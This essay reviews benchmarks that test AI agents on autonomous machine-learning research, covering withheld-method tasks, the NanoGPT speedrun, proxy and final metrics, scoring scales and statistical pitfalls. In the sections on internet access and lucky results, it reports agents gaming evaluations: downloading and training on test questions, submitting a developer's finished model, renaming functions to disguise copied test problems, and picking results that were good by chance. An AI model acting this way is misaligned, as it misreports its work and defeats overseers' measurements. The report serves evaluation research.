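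They judged the agent's method to be new and complementary to the withheld one. The agent's method explains the margin behind the model's decision, averages the explanation over noisy copies of the input and smooths it over time. Averaging over noisy copies is an established technique, so the combination is most of what is new. This was also the only task about explaining a model's predictions. It had no training procedure to improve, so the result is weak evidence that the agent could have found a better loss or update rule.

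### Having an idea and carrying it out

Giving an agent the withheld method helps to show whether it failed for lack of an idea or because it botched the experiments.

Epoch ran part of this test by accident, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while it was still preparing its results. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, dropped it after several negative experiments, and presented another change as its main novelty, though that change added little to the score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result.

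Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them. Fable 5.1 had the right method but rejected it based on its own experiments, possibly because SDPO is sensitive to details. Hübotter and colleagues found that training was much more stable when they changed the teacher slowly and replaced the KL divergence with a symmetric version. An agent that omits these changes or sets the learning rate badly could easily reject a good method, so poor tuning will also make an agent worse at discovering methods.

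Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a short description of each withheld idea, without code or settings, and no run reached its baseline. On the reinforcement-learning task, the idea was to train a generator that produces extra practice data. The agent's plan showed it had understood the idea, but its generator never produced any data. The agent kept predicting better results, and its final return was about a fiftieth of the baseline's.

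The team infers that execution is a stronger bottleneck than ideas. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it compares one hinted run per paper with ordinary runs that varied enormously. The hinted run beat the average ordinary run on three papers and did worse on two. It beat the best of three ordinary runs only on materials-science tokens, where it reached 83% of the withheld method's score, up from 49%. The hints may well have helped, but they did not make the agent reliable enough to beat a baseline whose code it already had.

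#### What hints bought in the speedrun

The forerunner from Meta and Edinburgh varied the amount of help more systematically. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks out of successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun, leaving out the record that came from a PyTorch upgrade. The agent started from one record's training script and tried to match the next record. It worked either without help or with one or more of three hints: pseudocode of the change, a description in plain language, and a short paper about it. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

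score = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

Muon's first record, for example, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. An agent that cut the time from 31.4 to 30.1 minutes would have recovered 1.3 of the 6.5 minutes Muon saved, or 20%.

The agents used o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with five search strategies and 20 attempts per search. Without hints, none of them recovered more than 20% on average. Hints raised the scores, but even with detailed hints the agents struggled to match the human records. Later records tended to be harder to match. Making 20 separate attempts generally worked at least as well as trying to improve earlier ones, which suggests that these agents learned little from their own results.

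When an agent is given a full description of the change, its remaining shortfall is mostly a failure to implement it. In mid-2025 that shortfall was large even for code that runs in minutes and has a known answer. The models tested then are long out of date, and more recent evidence points to rapid progress in choosing experiments. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 designed and interpreted experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts, though the problem was fixed in advance.

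### Similar ideas under different names

Garikaparthi and colleagues also compared the ideas behind the submissions and found much less variety than the submissions' names suggested. In the task of learning new image classes, all of the more than 20 runs they examined combined low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to a network) with a familiar penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier classes. The withheld method also uses low-rank adapters, but it separates the size of each update from its direction.

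The other papers gave similar results. On the task of matching images with captions, every submission trained the model to make higher-confidence matches. The team thinks agents settle early on an approach, often one from the baseline code, and then make local changes. Withholding the best method leaves the second-best ones visible, and these may steer the agent away from anything different.

The materials-science task shows another limit. The original method trained a model on a new data set built from thousands of collected documents, whereas the agents always wrote pattern-matching rules to protect chemical terms. The better solution required a lot of tedious data work, which an agent with 12 hours and $10 had good reason to avoid.

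Garikaparthi and colleagues report that agents frequently drifted into tuning hyperparameters and other surface details, even when the results suggested that the objective itself needed to change. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training rather than the approach. The team read more than 35 runs closely but doesn't count how many showed this drift. The drift also doesn't explain every failure, since many runs crashed or ran out of time.

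### How long a paper stays unseen

The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and by October at least two leading models had probably learned its contents. Epoch's task therefore tested whether models could discover the method for less than nine months. ResearchGym has the same problem because it uses papers from 2025. Filtering web searches doesn't help once the method is in the model's weights.

Astra searched for "SDPO" by name, which made it obvious that it already knew of the method. An agent that remembered only the central idea might not reveal this, and its submission would look like a discovery. A designer can ask the model to describe the paper before the run starts, but a failure to describe it doesn't prove that the model never read it. It would be safer to use a method that hasn't been published yet, if its authors agree. A task whose method the model already knows still has some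 value as a test of implementation, and Owen and Bye used the runs with Astra and Fable 5.1 this way.

Each fresh paper also takes a lot of computing time and human checking, so the samples are small. One success in 15 runs gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 32% for the true success rate, and that interval treats the runs as independent, although they came from only five papers. InnovationEval so far covers one paper. The agents it tested failed to match SDPO, but another paper from the same month might have been much easier or much harder. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the exercise with more papers.

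Choosing a successful paper also sets a demanding standard, because many research teams try to improve on a method like GRPO and conferences select from those that succeed. The benchmark therefore compares an agent's single attempt with the best of many human attempts. Testing whether the agent is worse than a typical researcher would require giving several human teams the same baseline, the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO.

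### When the agent finds a different method

This design doesn't require the agent to rediscover the withheld method, because the score depends on results. The time-series run got credit for a different method. In the speedrun, Zhao and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much time an agent saved and how close its code came to the human solution when agents had no hints, and a modest relationship when they had hints. Agents could save some time without finding the human solution, but the speedrun also rewards faster code, so the savings may not have come from new training methods.

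The comparison can still undervalue a different method. Researchers usually publish results on tasks where their method does well. An agent whose method improved results in biology but not chemistry would score poorly on a benchmark that used only the chemistry task, even if its method was as useful as SDPO. A method that needed less memory or trained more reliably at the same accuracy would earn no credit. A designer could reduce this bias by adding tasks from outside the paper and running the withheld method on them too.

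The remaining code can also favor the original method. SDPO can use detailed error messages, which GRPO does not use. Leaving those messages in the task may make an observant agent wonder what they are for, but without them the agent can build only the version of SDPO that uses successful attempts as feedback.

Wu argues in *InnovatorBench* that many benchmarks treat reproducing known results as success, which makes innovation hard to evaluate. This objection applies to the speedrun tasks with hints, but less to InnovationEval, where a model that hadn't read the paper would have had to work out the method. Still, a score measured against SDPO doesn't show whether a submission relied on an original idea, a good combination of old ones, or careful tuning. Epoch's researchers had to read the submissions to find that Sol had borrowed its method and that Fable 5's mechanism did nothing. A benchmark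 designer could also ask the withheld paper's authors to grade the submissions.

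## Setting the rules, the budget and the hidden final test

The same research problem can test different skills depending on the rules. A benchmark's designer has to decide what the agent may edit, how long it may explore, what it may measure, what carries over into the final run, and whether it can use the internet. A proxy metric is a measurement that takes little compute and that the agent may consult while it works. The final metric determines the score, and the benchmark computes it after the agent has stopped.

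*AI4AI-Bench*, which Chi and colleagues released in August 2026, clearly separates tuning hyperparameters from changing the method. Each of its ten tasks freezes a research repository from a different family of training algorithms, and the agent has to improve the algorithm. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead starts with a raw language model and must score as high as possible on one named test, such as grade-school math problems. *AutoResearchExam*, which Bespoke Labs published in September 2026, has 29 machine-learning research tasks.

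| | AI4AI-Bench | PostTrainBench | AutoResearchExam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the agent | 4 hours on one B300 GPU | 10 hours on one H100 GPU | 24 hours |
| Feedback while it works | Proxy metric, without limit | The target test itself | Validation score after each submission |
| What it hands in | Source code, which then trains a new model for up to 12 hours | A trained model | Any number of solutions |

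### One task from start to finish

One of Chi and colleagues' repositories trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The supplied code uses GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that SDPO improved on, and generates its own practice boards. The agent learns at the start that the untrained model solves 60 of the 512 final boards (11.7%) and that training with the supplied code raises this to 87 (17.0%).

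The agent then has four hours to edit the code and test its ideas. After each experiment it can run a script that measures the proxy metric, the solve rate on four public banks of boards. The 512 final boards come from different random seeds, and the agent never sees them. The supplied recipe takes 2,746 seconds (about 46 minutes), so the agent has time for about five such runs. Its instructions are to keep the best trustworthy version as a fallback and to go on exploring as long as it can still finish and interpret another experiment.

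At the end, the agent hands in a patch, a list of its changes to the source code. The benchmark applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and retrains from the original model. No trained weights, practice boards or recorded games carry over. Training is limited to 12 hours. An evaluator that Chi and colleagues fixed in advance then tests the last three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on the 512 boards, and the best of the three scores is the final result. The baseline, the repository's own code, goes through the same procedure on the same hardware.

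Chi and colleagues tried 29 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and level of reasoning effort. Five produced submissions that solved every board. These submissions gave up reinforcement learning, generated large numbers of boards, labeled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate it. One also let the model play and added the correct move for each position it reached.

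Training on a solver's labels changes the method, since it adds a new source of supervision, and the task explicitly allows it. But it works because a program can find the best moves in Sokoban. People use reinforcement learning for long tasks mostly where no such program exists, so the perfect scores are not evidence of a better reinforcement-learning algorithm. A designer who wanted agents to find a better algorithm would have to forbid labels from a solver or choose a game that no solver can play with little compute.

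### What the agent may edit

Chi and colleagues let the agent change everything except the evaluation, to see which part of the system it chooses to work on. This also lets the agent turn the task into a different one. In another of the ten tasks, the supplied code deletes about 70% of a language model's weights in a single pass, without any training. The pruned model has a perplexity of 53.4, meaning it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 53 equally likely tokens. One submission then trained the pruned model in two rounds to imitate the original, which lowered the perplexity to just over 13. The rules permit this, but retraining a pruned model is a different problem from pruning it well in one pass.

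That case also shows a weakness in the baseline. Chi and colleagues stress that the baseline and the submission differ only in their source code and have the same budget, but the two don't necessarily use the same amount of it. The supplied Sokoban code stops after 46 minutes, whereas the agent must write a recipe that makes meaningful use of the 12 hours, almost 16 times as long. A submission could therefore beat the baseline just by training longer, which is a tuning change. A second baseline, using the supplied code with its step limit raised to fill the 12 hours, would separate the effect of longer training from that of other changes.

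PostTrainBench is even more open-ended. The agent receives no starting code, data or settings, and has to build the whole training procedure. Chi and colleagues object that agents can improve their results most through the choice of data and starting model, rather than by changing the loss. But the rules fix the starting model, though some agents broke them. The results of Rank and colleagues support the objection about data. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and most used later attempts to refine their data, formatting and hyperparameters.

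Some progress on PostTrainBench is also easy. The raw models averaged 7.5%, partly because they often gave answers in the wrong format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised that to 18.1% without any training. The best agent in the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, reached 23.2%, so the examples alone produced two-thirds of its gain over the raw models. The official versions of the same models, which their developers trained for general use, averaged 51.1%. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expect progress up to about 30% to be relatively easy, and think that approaching the official models will probably require distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

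A designer can also restrict the training data. In one *Singularity-Bench* (2026) task, the agent gives a small Llama model extra training before a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. The agent can't change the architecture and may train only on the supplied texts and the model's own output. In the same suite's pretraining task, the agent chooses the size and architecture of a new model and has 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs. Faster low-level code lets the agent train a larger model within the time limit, so good engineering can substitute for a better training method.

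### How long it may explore

A short budget favors tuning. A better learning rate improves the next run, while a new loss has to be written, debugged and tuned before it gets a fair test. With time for five Sokoban runs, an agent can try five learning rates or use all five runs on one new loss.

A benchmark can add to this bias by rewarding early gains. AutoResearchExam ranks agents by their average hidden-test result over the whole run:

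AUARC = (r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + …)/T

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive results on a common scale, Δt is how long each one stood, and T is the length of the run. Suppose that in a 24-hour run, one agent reaches 0.3 after an hour of tuning and never improves again. It scores 0.3 × 23/24 = 0.29. Another works on a new method for 12 hours without a result and then reaches 0.5. It scores 0.5 × 12/24 = 0.25 and ranks lower, although it found the better solution.

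Longer runs change the results. In AutoResearchExam, GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours and Claude Fable 5.1 led after that. Muse Spark 1.3 improved late most often, with about 79% of its runs still making progress after the twelfth hour. On the speedrun's optimizer track, Prime Intellect found that Claude Fable 5's best recipe after 24 hours needed 3,010 training steps, and its best after 8.7 days needed 2,726. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost level after a day, at 3,125 and 3,120 steps. Kimi K3 then got down to 2,930 in 3.6 days, while Sonnet 5 had reached only 3,105 when its record ended after two days.

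But agents don't always use the time they have. Rank and colleagues found that agents averaged 10 to 12% on PostTrainBench in an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. When the team offered 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth hour, and the team abandoned the experiment. These comparisons measure only scores, so they don't show whether agents with more time tried new methods or kept tuning.

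Long runs are also hard to repeat because each one uses so much compute. If single results vary with a standard deviation s, the average of n attempts has a standard error of s/√n. With 96 GPU-hours, a designer can run 24 attempts of four hours each or four attempts of 24 hours each. If s stays the same, the standard error is about 2.4 times as large with four attempts. In AI4AI-Bench, 290 attempts of up to 16 hours add up to as many as 4,640 GPU-hours, and each configuration got only one attempt per task. On Sokoban, Claude Opus 5 solved every board at its three lower levels of reasoning effort, but only 21% and 23% of them at the two highest. One attempt at each level isn't enough to tell whether the extra reasoning hurt or the agent was unlucky in its choice of approach.

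Chi and colleagues' split between four hours of exploration and a 12-hour final run is a compromise. Researchers similarly dismiss most ideas after a short test and save the long run for the best one, but the agent has to submit a 12-hour recipe that it has never run to the end. Eleven complete patches started the final run but produced no valid model, most often because the code didn't save a model that the evaluator could load.

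### What it may measure

A proxy that resembles the final metric too closely lets the agent fit the test. A proxy that differs too much gives it poor guidance. AI4AI-Bench has examples across the whole range:

| Task | Proxy metric | Final metric |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights of 72 image models | Accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet-V2 images | Accuracy on all 10,000 |
| Training a reward model, which rates answers | 512 pairs of answers from RewardBench | All 2,985 pairs |
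| Pruning a language model | Perplexity on validation text | Perplexity on test text |
| Distilling a math model from a larger one | 500 problems from MATH-500 | 60 problems from the AIME competition |
| Generating molecules | Share of valid, unique and new molecules | Likelihood of real test molecules |

In the first two rows, the proxy's data are part of the final test, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. They guarantee that an agent cannot compute its final score before it stops, but not that the agent has seen none of the data used to compute that score. Running a full, separate evaluation as the proxy would use up too much of the four hours.

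How much this matters depends on the share f of the final test that the agent can see:

final gain = f × (gain on the shared data) + (1 − f) × (gain on the rest)

For the image models, f is 0.2. An agent that gained four points on the shared images and nothing on the others would gain 0.8 points overall, enough to go from the baseline's 68.6% to 69.4%, the most common result. This is a real risk because agents can test very many combinations. One submission scored a set of weights in 0.38 seconds, compared with about 190 seconds for the supplied code.

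The overlap probably distorted the score only slightly, though. That submission's best combination reached 70.25% on the proxy images, and the lowest final score of any submission was 69.2%. If the agent handed in that combination, its accuracy on the unseen images was at least 68.9%, so the overlap added at most about 0.3 points. Chi and colleagues could easily remove the doubt by scoring only the 8,000 images the agent had not seen.

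The molecule task has the opposite problem. Its proxy checks the molecules the model generates, while the final metric measures how much probability the model assigns to real ones. An agent can improve the proxy without improving the final metric. The agent can also look at the likelihood of validation molecules, which is closer to the final metric, but it has to realize that this is the better guide.

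The last step of the procedure can also inflate scores slightly, because the best of three checkpoints counts and a submission can gain from chance variation on the final test. If three checkpoints are equally good and their results are independent, the best result is on average 0.85 standard errors above their true solve rate. At a solve rate of 17% on 512 boards, that is 1.4 percentage points, or about seven boards. Checkpoints from one run make similar mistakes, so the real advantage is smaller, but a recipe that saves three checkpoints still benefits compared with one that saves only the last.

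AutoResearchExam uses a hidden test to measure how far agents overfit. The agent may submit as often as it likes and sees a validation score each time. Whenever a submission sets a new best validation score, the benchmark also runs it on the hidden test, without showing the agent the result. In one example, where the task was to make a language model run faster on ordinary processors, a solution by Claude Fable 5.1 raised the best validation score but lowered the hidden test score, so it would have counted as an improvement on validation score alone.

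Bespoke Labs summarizes the difference as a relative gap, (V − T)/max(|V|, |T|), where V and T are the time-averaged results on validation and hidden test. It rightly cautions that a gap does not prove overfitting. The hidden test may be harder, and the highest of many noisy validation scores will usually be too high even if the agent did nothing to exploit the noise. Across models, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the hidden-test result (r = −0.26).

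A stricter design uses different tests for the final score. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents improve a language model over five rounds and see proxy results after each, but the reported scores come from separate benchmarks. On these benchmarks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base by between −1.2 points (code) and +2.8 points (medicine). Such small changes could come from overfitting to the proxies or from training that achieved little, so a designer should report the proxy gains alongside them.

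PostTrainBench gives agents a script that runs the target test while they work, so little of the test is hidden from them. On a test of calling software functions, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which questions the model it was training had failed and wrote training examples for those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, although the agent copied no questions.

### What carries over

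On PostTrainBench the agent submits a trained model, so exploration and training must both fit within the same ten hours. In a run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model to write Python functions. It began training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours, and lost more than half of its time budget when the training timed out. With under four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and later used 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, but the result depended a good deal on one bad estimate of training time.

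Carrying over only source code avoids this, because the final run has its own budget. It also confirms that the code works without the agent's help, and stops an agent from submitting a checkpoint that scored well by luck, as both agents tried to do in Epoch's test of SDPO.

Source code can still contain the results of a search. An agent that has tuned 20 hyperparameters writes their values into the file, and in the image-model task it could write down all 72 weights. The final run would then use exactly the same values. To test whether a method works without that tuning, a designer has to run the code on a data set or model that the agent did not have.

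A short note may capture much of what an agent learns in a long run. On 22 tasks, Bespoke Labs condensed the insights from earlier runs into a single sentence and gave it to agents at the start of a shorter run. Claude Opus 5's average hidden-test result rose from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after a full run. The sentence therefore provided about 70% of the full run's improvement. A benchmark that allows notes from earlier attempts would test something quite different from one where every agent starts fresh.

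### Whether it has internet access

Forbidding internet access makes a benchmark less realistic, since researchers use the internet all the time, but allowing it lets agents download the answer. Rank and colleagues forbade training on test data and substituting another model for the one supplied, and used a language model as a judge to enforce both rules. The judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 downloaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and repeated them ten times in its training data. Kimi K2.5 failed to train its model and submitted the developer's finished version instead.

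Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, had the most flags, with 12 across 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so agents didn't need to cheat to do well. Some violations may have been mistakes. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a file labeled "train" that contained the test questions.

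A run that the judge flags receives the untrained model's score, so gains from detected cheating don't count toward the averages. But the judge can miss cheating and can flag honest runs. Technical barriers are more reliable where they are possible. AutoResearchExam cuts off internet access and grades submissions in a separate container, and the Sokoban task bars outside boards, demonstrations and weights.

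Copying a published method is a subtler problem because it breaks no rule against cheating. PreTrainBench, a benchmark from December 2026, gives agents 16 H100 GPUs, 24 hours and internet access. Critics ask whether it measures research or the reuse of known methods. The same question applies to any open pretraining task, since the NanoGPT speedrun alone has dozens of tested improvements with public code. An agent that finds these improvements, combines them and gets them to run on new hardware has done useful engineering, but it hasn't invented anything.

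A designer can let agents use the internet and still measure invention if the baseline is the best public recipe, tuned for the same hardware and the same 24 hours. Somebody has to update that baseline whenever a better recipe appears, and scores from before and after an update would not be comparable.

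## Turning results into a score

The final tests in AI4AI-Bench produce ten results that can't be averaged directly, including a solve rate for Sokoban, a perplexity for the pruned language model and an aesthetic rating for generated images. To combine such results, a designer picks two reference points for each task and reports where a submission falls between them. The lower point is often the baseline. The upper point may be a perfect result, a human record or the result in a published paper, and the same submission can look strong or weak depending on which one the designer picks.

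### A scale that ends at perfection

Chi and colleagues use three reference points. A model with no information about the task scores 0, the baseline scores 0.1, and the best value the metric can take scores 1. A submission that yields no model also scores 0. If φ(x) is the result x, converted so that higher is better, a submission that beats the baseline scores:

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(baseline)) / (φ(optimum) − φ(baseline))

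A submission that falls short of the baseline scores:

score = 0.1 × (φ(x) − φ(uninformative)) / (φ(baseline) − φ(uninformative))

φ(x) is x for a solve rate and −ln x for a perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so taking the logarithm recovers the quantity that training reduces.

In the pruning task, the baseline has a perplexity of 53.4 and the best submissions reached 13.0. The optimum is 1, the perplexity of a model that predicts every token with certainty. Since ln 53.4 = 3.98, ln 13.0 = 2.56 and ln 1 = 0, the score is:

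0.1 + 0.9 × (3.98 − 2.56)/3.98 = 0.42

Scoring on raw perplexity would give 0.1 + 0.9 × (53.4 − 13.0)/(53.4 − 1) = 0.79, which would make the submission look close to the maximum score of 1. Halving the perplexity always lowers the cross-entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69, but on the raw scale a drop from 50 to 25 would count 25 times as much as a drop from 2 to 1. The table compares the two scales on three real submissions and a hypothetical one.

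| Perplexity | Score from raw perplexity | Score from its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 53.4 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 42.9 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 20.4 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 13.0 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 2.0 (imaginary) | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The choice of optimum is harder to defend. In the molecule task, the optimum is a negative log-likelihood of 0, which no model can reach. The model would have to give every test molecule a probability of 1, but the probabilities of different molecules can't add up to more than 1. With 10,000 different molecules, the average negative log-likelihood can't fall below ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The baseline is 65.8, and the best submission reached 63.7, which gave it a score of 0.13.

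A small model may also be unable to achieve a perfect result. One task fine-tunes a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,005 programming exercises and tests it on 175 others. The baseline passes 12.7% of the time and the best submission passed 13.8%, for a score of 0.11. If an agent found a method that raised the pass rate to 20%, that would be impressive for such a model, but the score would be only 0.1 + 0.9 × (20 − 12.7)/(100 − 12.7) = 0.18. If no training method could raise the model's pass rate above 25%, a scale ending there would give the same result 0.63.

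Nobody knows the best achievable result, so Chi and colleagues take the optimum from the definition of the metric. This keeps old scores valid when somebody finds a better method. They conclude that even the best system, Claude Opus 5 with an average of 0.250, closes less than a fifth of the distance to the optimum. But part of that distance may be impossible to close, which weakens their conclusion.

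Sokoban, where a perfect score is possible, also has an outsized effect on the averages. Opus 5 averaged 0.278 at high reasoning effort and 0.190 at the next level up. Its Sokoban score fell from 1.0 to 0.144, which accounts for 0.086 of that 0.088 difference.

An agent can lose at most 0.1 by falling below the baseline and can gain up to 0.9 by beating it. If a new method has a one-in-five chance of a perfect result and otherwise produces no usable model, it scores 0.2 on average, twice as much as the unchanged baseline. Chi and colleagues also intend the score as a reward for training agents, which would encourage those agents to take risks. That may be useful in a search for new methods, but it would be a bad habit in an agent that maintains a working system.

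### The share of the human gap

The upper reference point can instead be something that people have achieved. In August 2026 Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models on the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents had no internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, the human record was 2,600, and Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726:

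(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7%

The upper end is clearly attainable, but the two ends come from different tests. The contest had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. The human record had been claimed under the contest's rules, but the organizers had not yet accepted it. If the record recipe also needed 40 extra steps to pass the stricter test, Fable 5's share would be 564/650, or 86.8%.

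The human record also changes. When Prime Intellect ran agents on the same track in spring 2026, it gave the human baseline as 2,990 steps. Against that record, the 2,726-step recipe would have closed 188% of the gap, so any score given as a share of the gap needs to include the date of the record.

### Experts and published results

The human result can also come from individual experts. RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with experts working under the same conditions. It has seven tasks, for which 61 experts made 71 attempts. According to METR's summary, agents did better than the experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. The models are two years old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows why a claim that an agent beats experts should include the budget.

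Recruiting experts is slow and expensive, and published papers supply a human result for free. *AIRS-Bench* gives a score of 1 to the best published result and 0 to the worst result from any run in the study. It first converts each result s into:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect result|

On this scale, cutting the error to a tenth always counts the same, whether accuracy rises from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%.

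One task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The best published accuracy was 90.5%, and an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reached 93.1%. If the worst run were 50% accurate, the agent's score would be (1.16 − 0.30)/(1.02 − 0.30) = 1.19. An agent with 85% accuracy would score 0.72, but its score would rise to 0.77 if an agent with only 30% accuracy joined the study. Adding a weaker agent can thus raise the score of every other agent that falls short of the published result.

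Agents beat the published result at least once on four of the 20 tasks, but some of these results seem to have been easy to beat. In the sentence task, the published method fine-tunes a single language model, while the agent fine-tuned two and trained a small third model to combine their outputs. On a task about working out what a pronoun refers to, the published result dates from 2020, and the agent fine-tuned a model from 2021. On a forecasting task, the published system had never trained on the data set, but the agent trained a network on it. Combining models and using newer ones are sensible engineering, and the original researchers may not have been trying to get the highest possible score. The study also ran 14 agents at least ten times each, so the best result on each task comes from at least 140 attempts.

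### What the same money would buy from a person

A score that compares an agent's result with a record or a paper doesn't account for how much the agent spent. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that does, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human would improve a result by the same amount. The agent would improve it more on a smaller budget, and the human would on a larger one.

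To apply it to the wall-clock track of the speedrun, METR first had to estimate what human progress costs. Two prolific contributors told METR that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 142 hours. A language model estimated the effort behind the other records from their code, and METR corrected those estimates upward to match the interviews. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

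It then ran six models, starting each from the March 2026 record, for up to five days and $10,000 each, including GPU costs. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. At that budget, the agent and a human would each have made training about 1.3% faster. By the end of its run, the agent had made training about 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero.

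The result depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The agents made much of their progress early and then slowed down, so if human work is cheap, the human overtakes them almost immediately. METR argues that the ranking of models is more robust than the dollar figures. That is broadly plausible, although GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row.

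The true human cost may well be higher than $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also left out the work of researchers whose papers the contributors used. Including any of this work would lengthen the agents' horizons.

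Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs, partly because each agent had 32 GPUs available all the time. METR thinks a more economical setup would lower the cost without changing the horizons dramatically. The measure also depends on an agent's progress slowing faster than a human's. If an agent kept pace with people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon.

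### How a useless change wins

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress while they were running. When METR ran their final solutions again, the progress disappeared, because the agents had selected results that were good by chance.

On the optimizer track, the final loss of a single training run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013 across seeds (derived from the margin in Prime Intellect's test, described below). Suppose a recipe has a true average loss of 3.2800, and an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, with one run each. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically 2.5 standard deviations better than the average, so the best run would have a loss of about 3.2767. With 1,000 such changes, it would be about 3.2758.

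An agent that keeps the winner and reports its score has found no improvement, even though every number in its report is correct. Epoch's agents did much the same when they repeated training runs in the hope of getting good checkpoints by chance. Running the winner again with new seeds, and leaving out the result that got it selected, corrects the error. In this example, the repeat runs would average 3.2800.

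Luck can also affect the score within a single training run. Some of METR's agents stopped training at the first check where the validation loss reached the target. The loss fluctuates between checks, so it may reach the target once before it is reliably that low. METR regards stopping this way as a form of reward hacking.

### A one-in-a-thousand rule

Prime Intellect built its test for records after agents in earlier experiments had exploited the freedom to choose how many runs to count. An agent with that freedom can keep adding runs until the average happens to dip below the target. The rule now works as follows:

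1. The agent runs a command that trains its recipe eight times, on fixed seeds that it can't change.
2. The command writes a log with the exact source code and all eight final losses.
3. A verification script, which the agent can't edit, accepts the record only if the eight losses average less than 3.27859. The official target is 3.28.

The margin of 0.00141 makes it unlikely that a recipe passes by luck. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0013, the average of eight runs has a standard error of 0.0013/√8 = 0.00046. The margin is then about 3.1 standard errors, so a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

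A recipe can also fail even though its true average loss is below the target. With a true average of 3.2790, it would pass only about one time in five. An agent can improve those odds by adding training steps, which lower the loss further. The baseline needed 3,290 steps instead of 3,250 for the same reason.

The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to a single recipe. If an agent submitted 50 different recipes whose true average was exactly 3.28, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The fixed seeds prevent an agent from rerunning the same code with new random numbers, but a trivial edit can change the eight results almost as much as new seeds would. The organizers could guard against this by retesting each agent's final recipe on unused seeds.

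#### The same seed, a different result

Runs with the same seed can still give different results. A computer rounds every sum to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can differ from run to run, and training magnifies the tiny differences.

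Changing the hardware can make the effect much larger. In *rig logs*, the records of another training project, the same configuration and seed gave losses that differed by 0.004 to 0.023 between 8 and 16 chips. That is as large as the difference between seeds in that project. Reproducing a result therefore requires knowing the number of chips as well as the seed.

On the speedrun's hardware, results vary much less between runs with the same seed than between seeds. An agent can therefore run the old recipe and the new one on the same seed, so that most of the seed's effect cancels out when it compares them. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell its agents about this, and agents in 42 runs discovered it for themselves.

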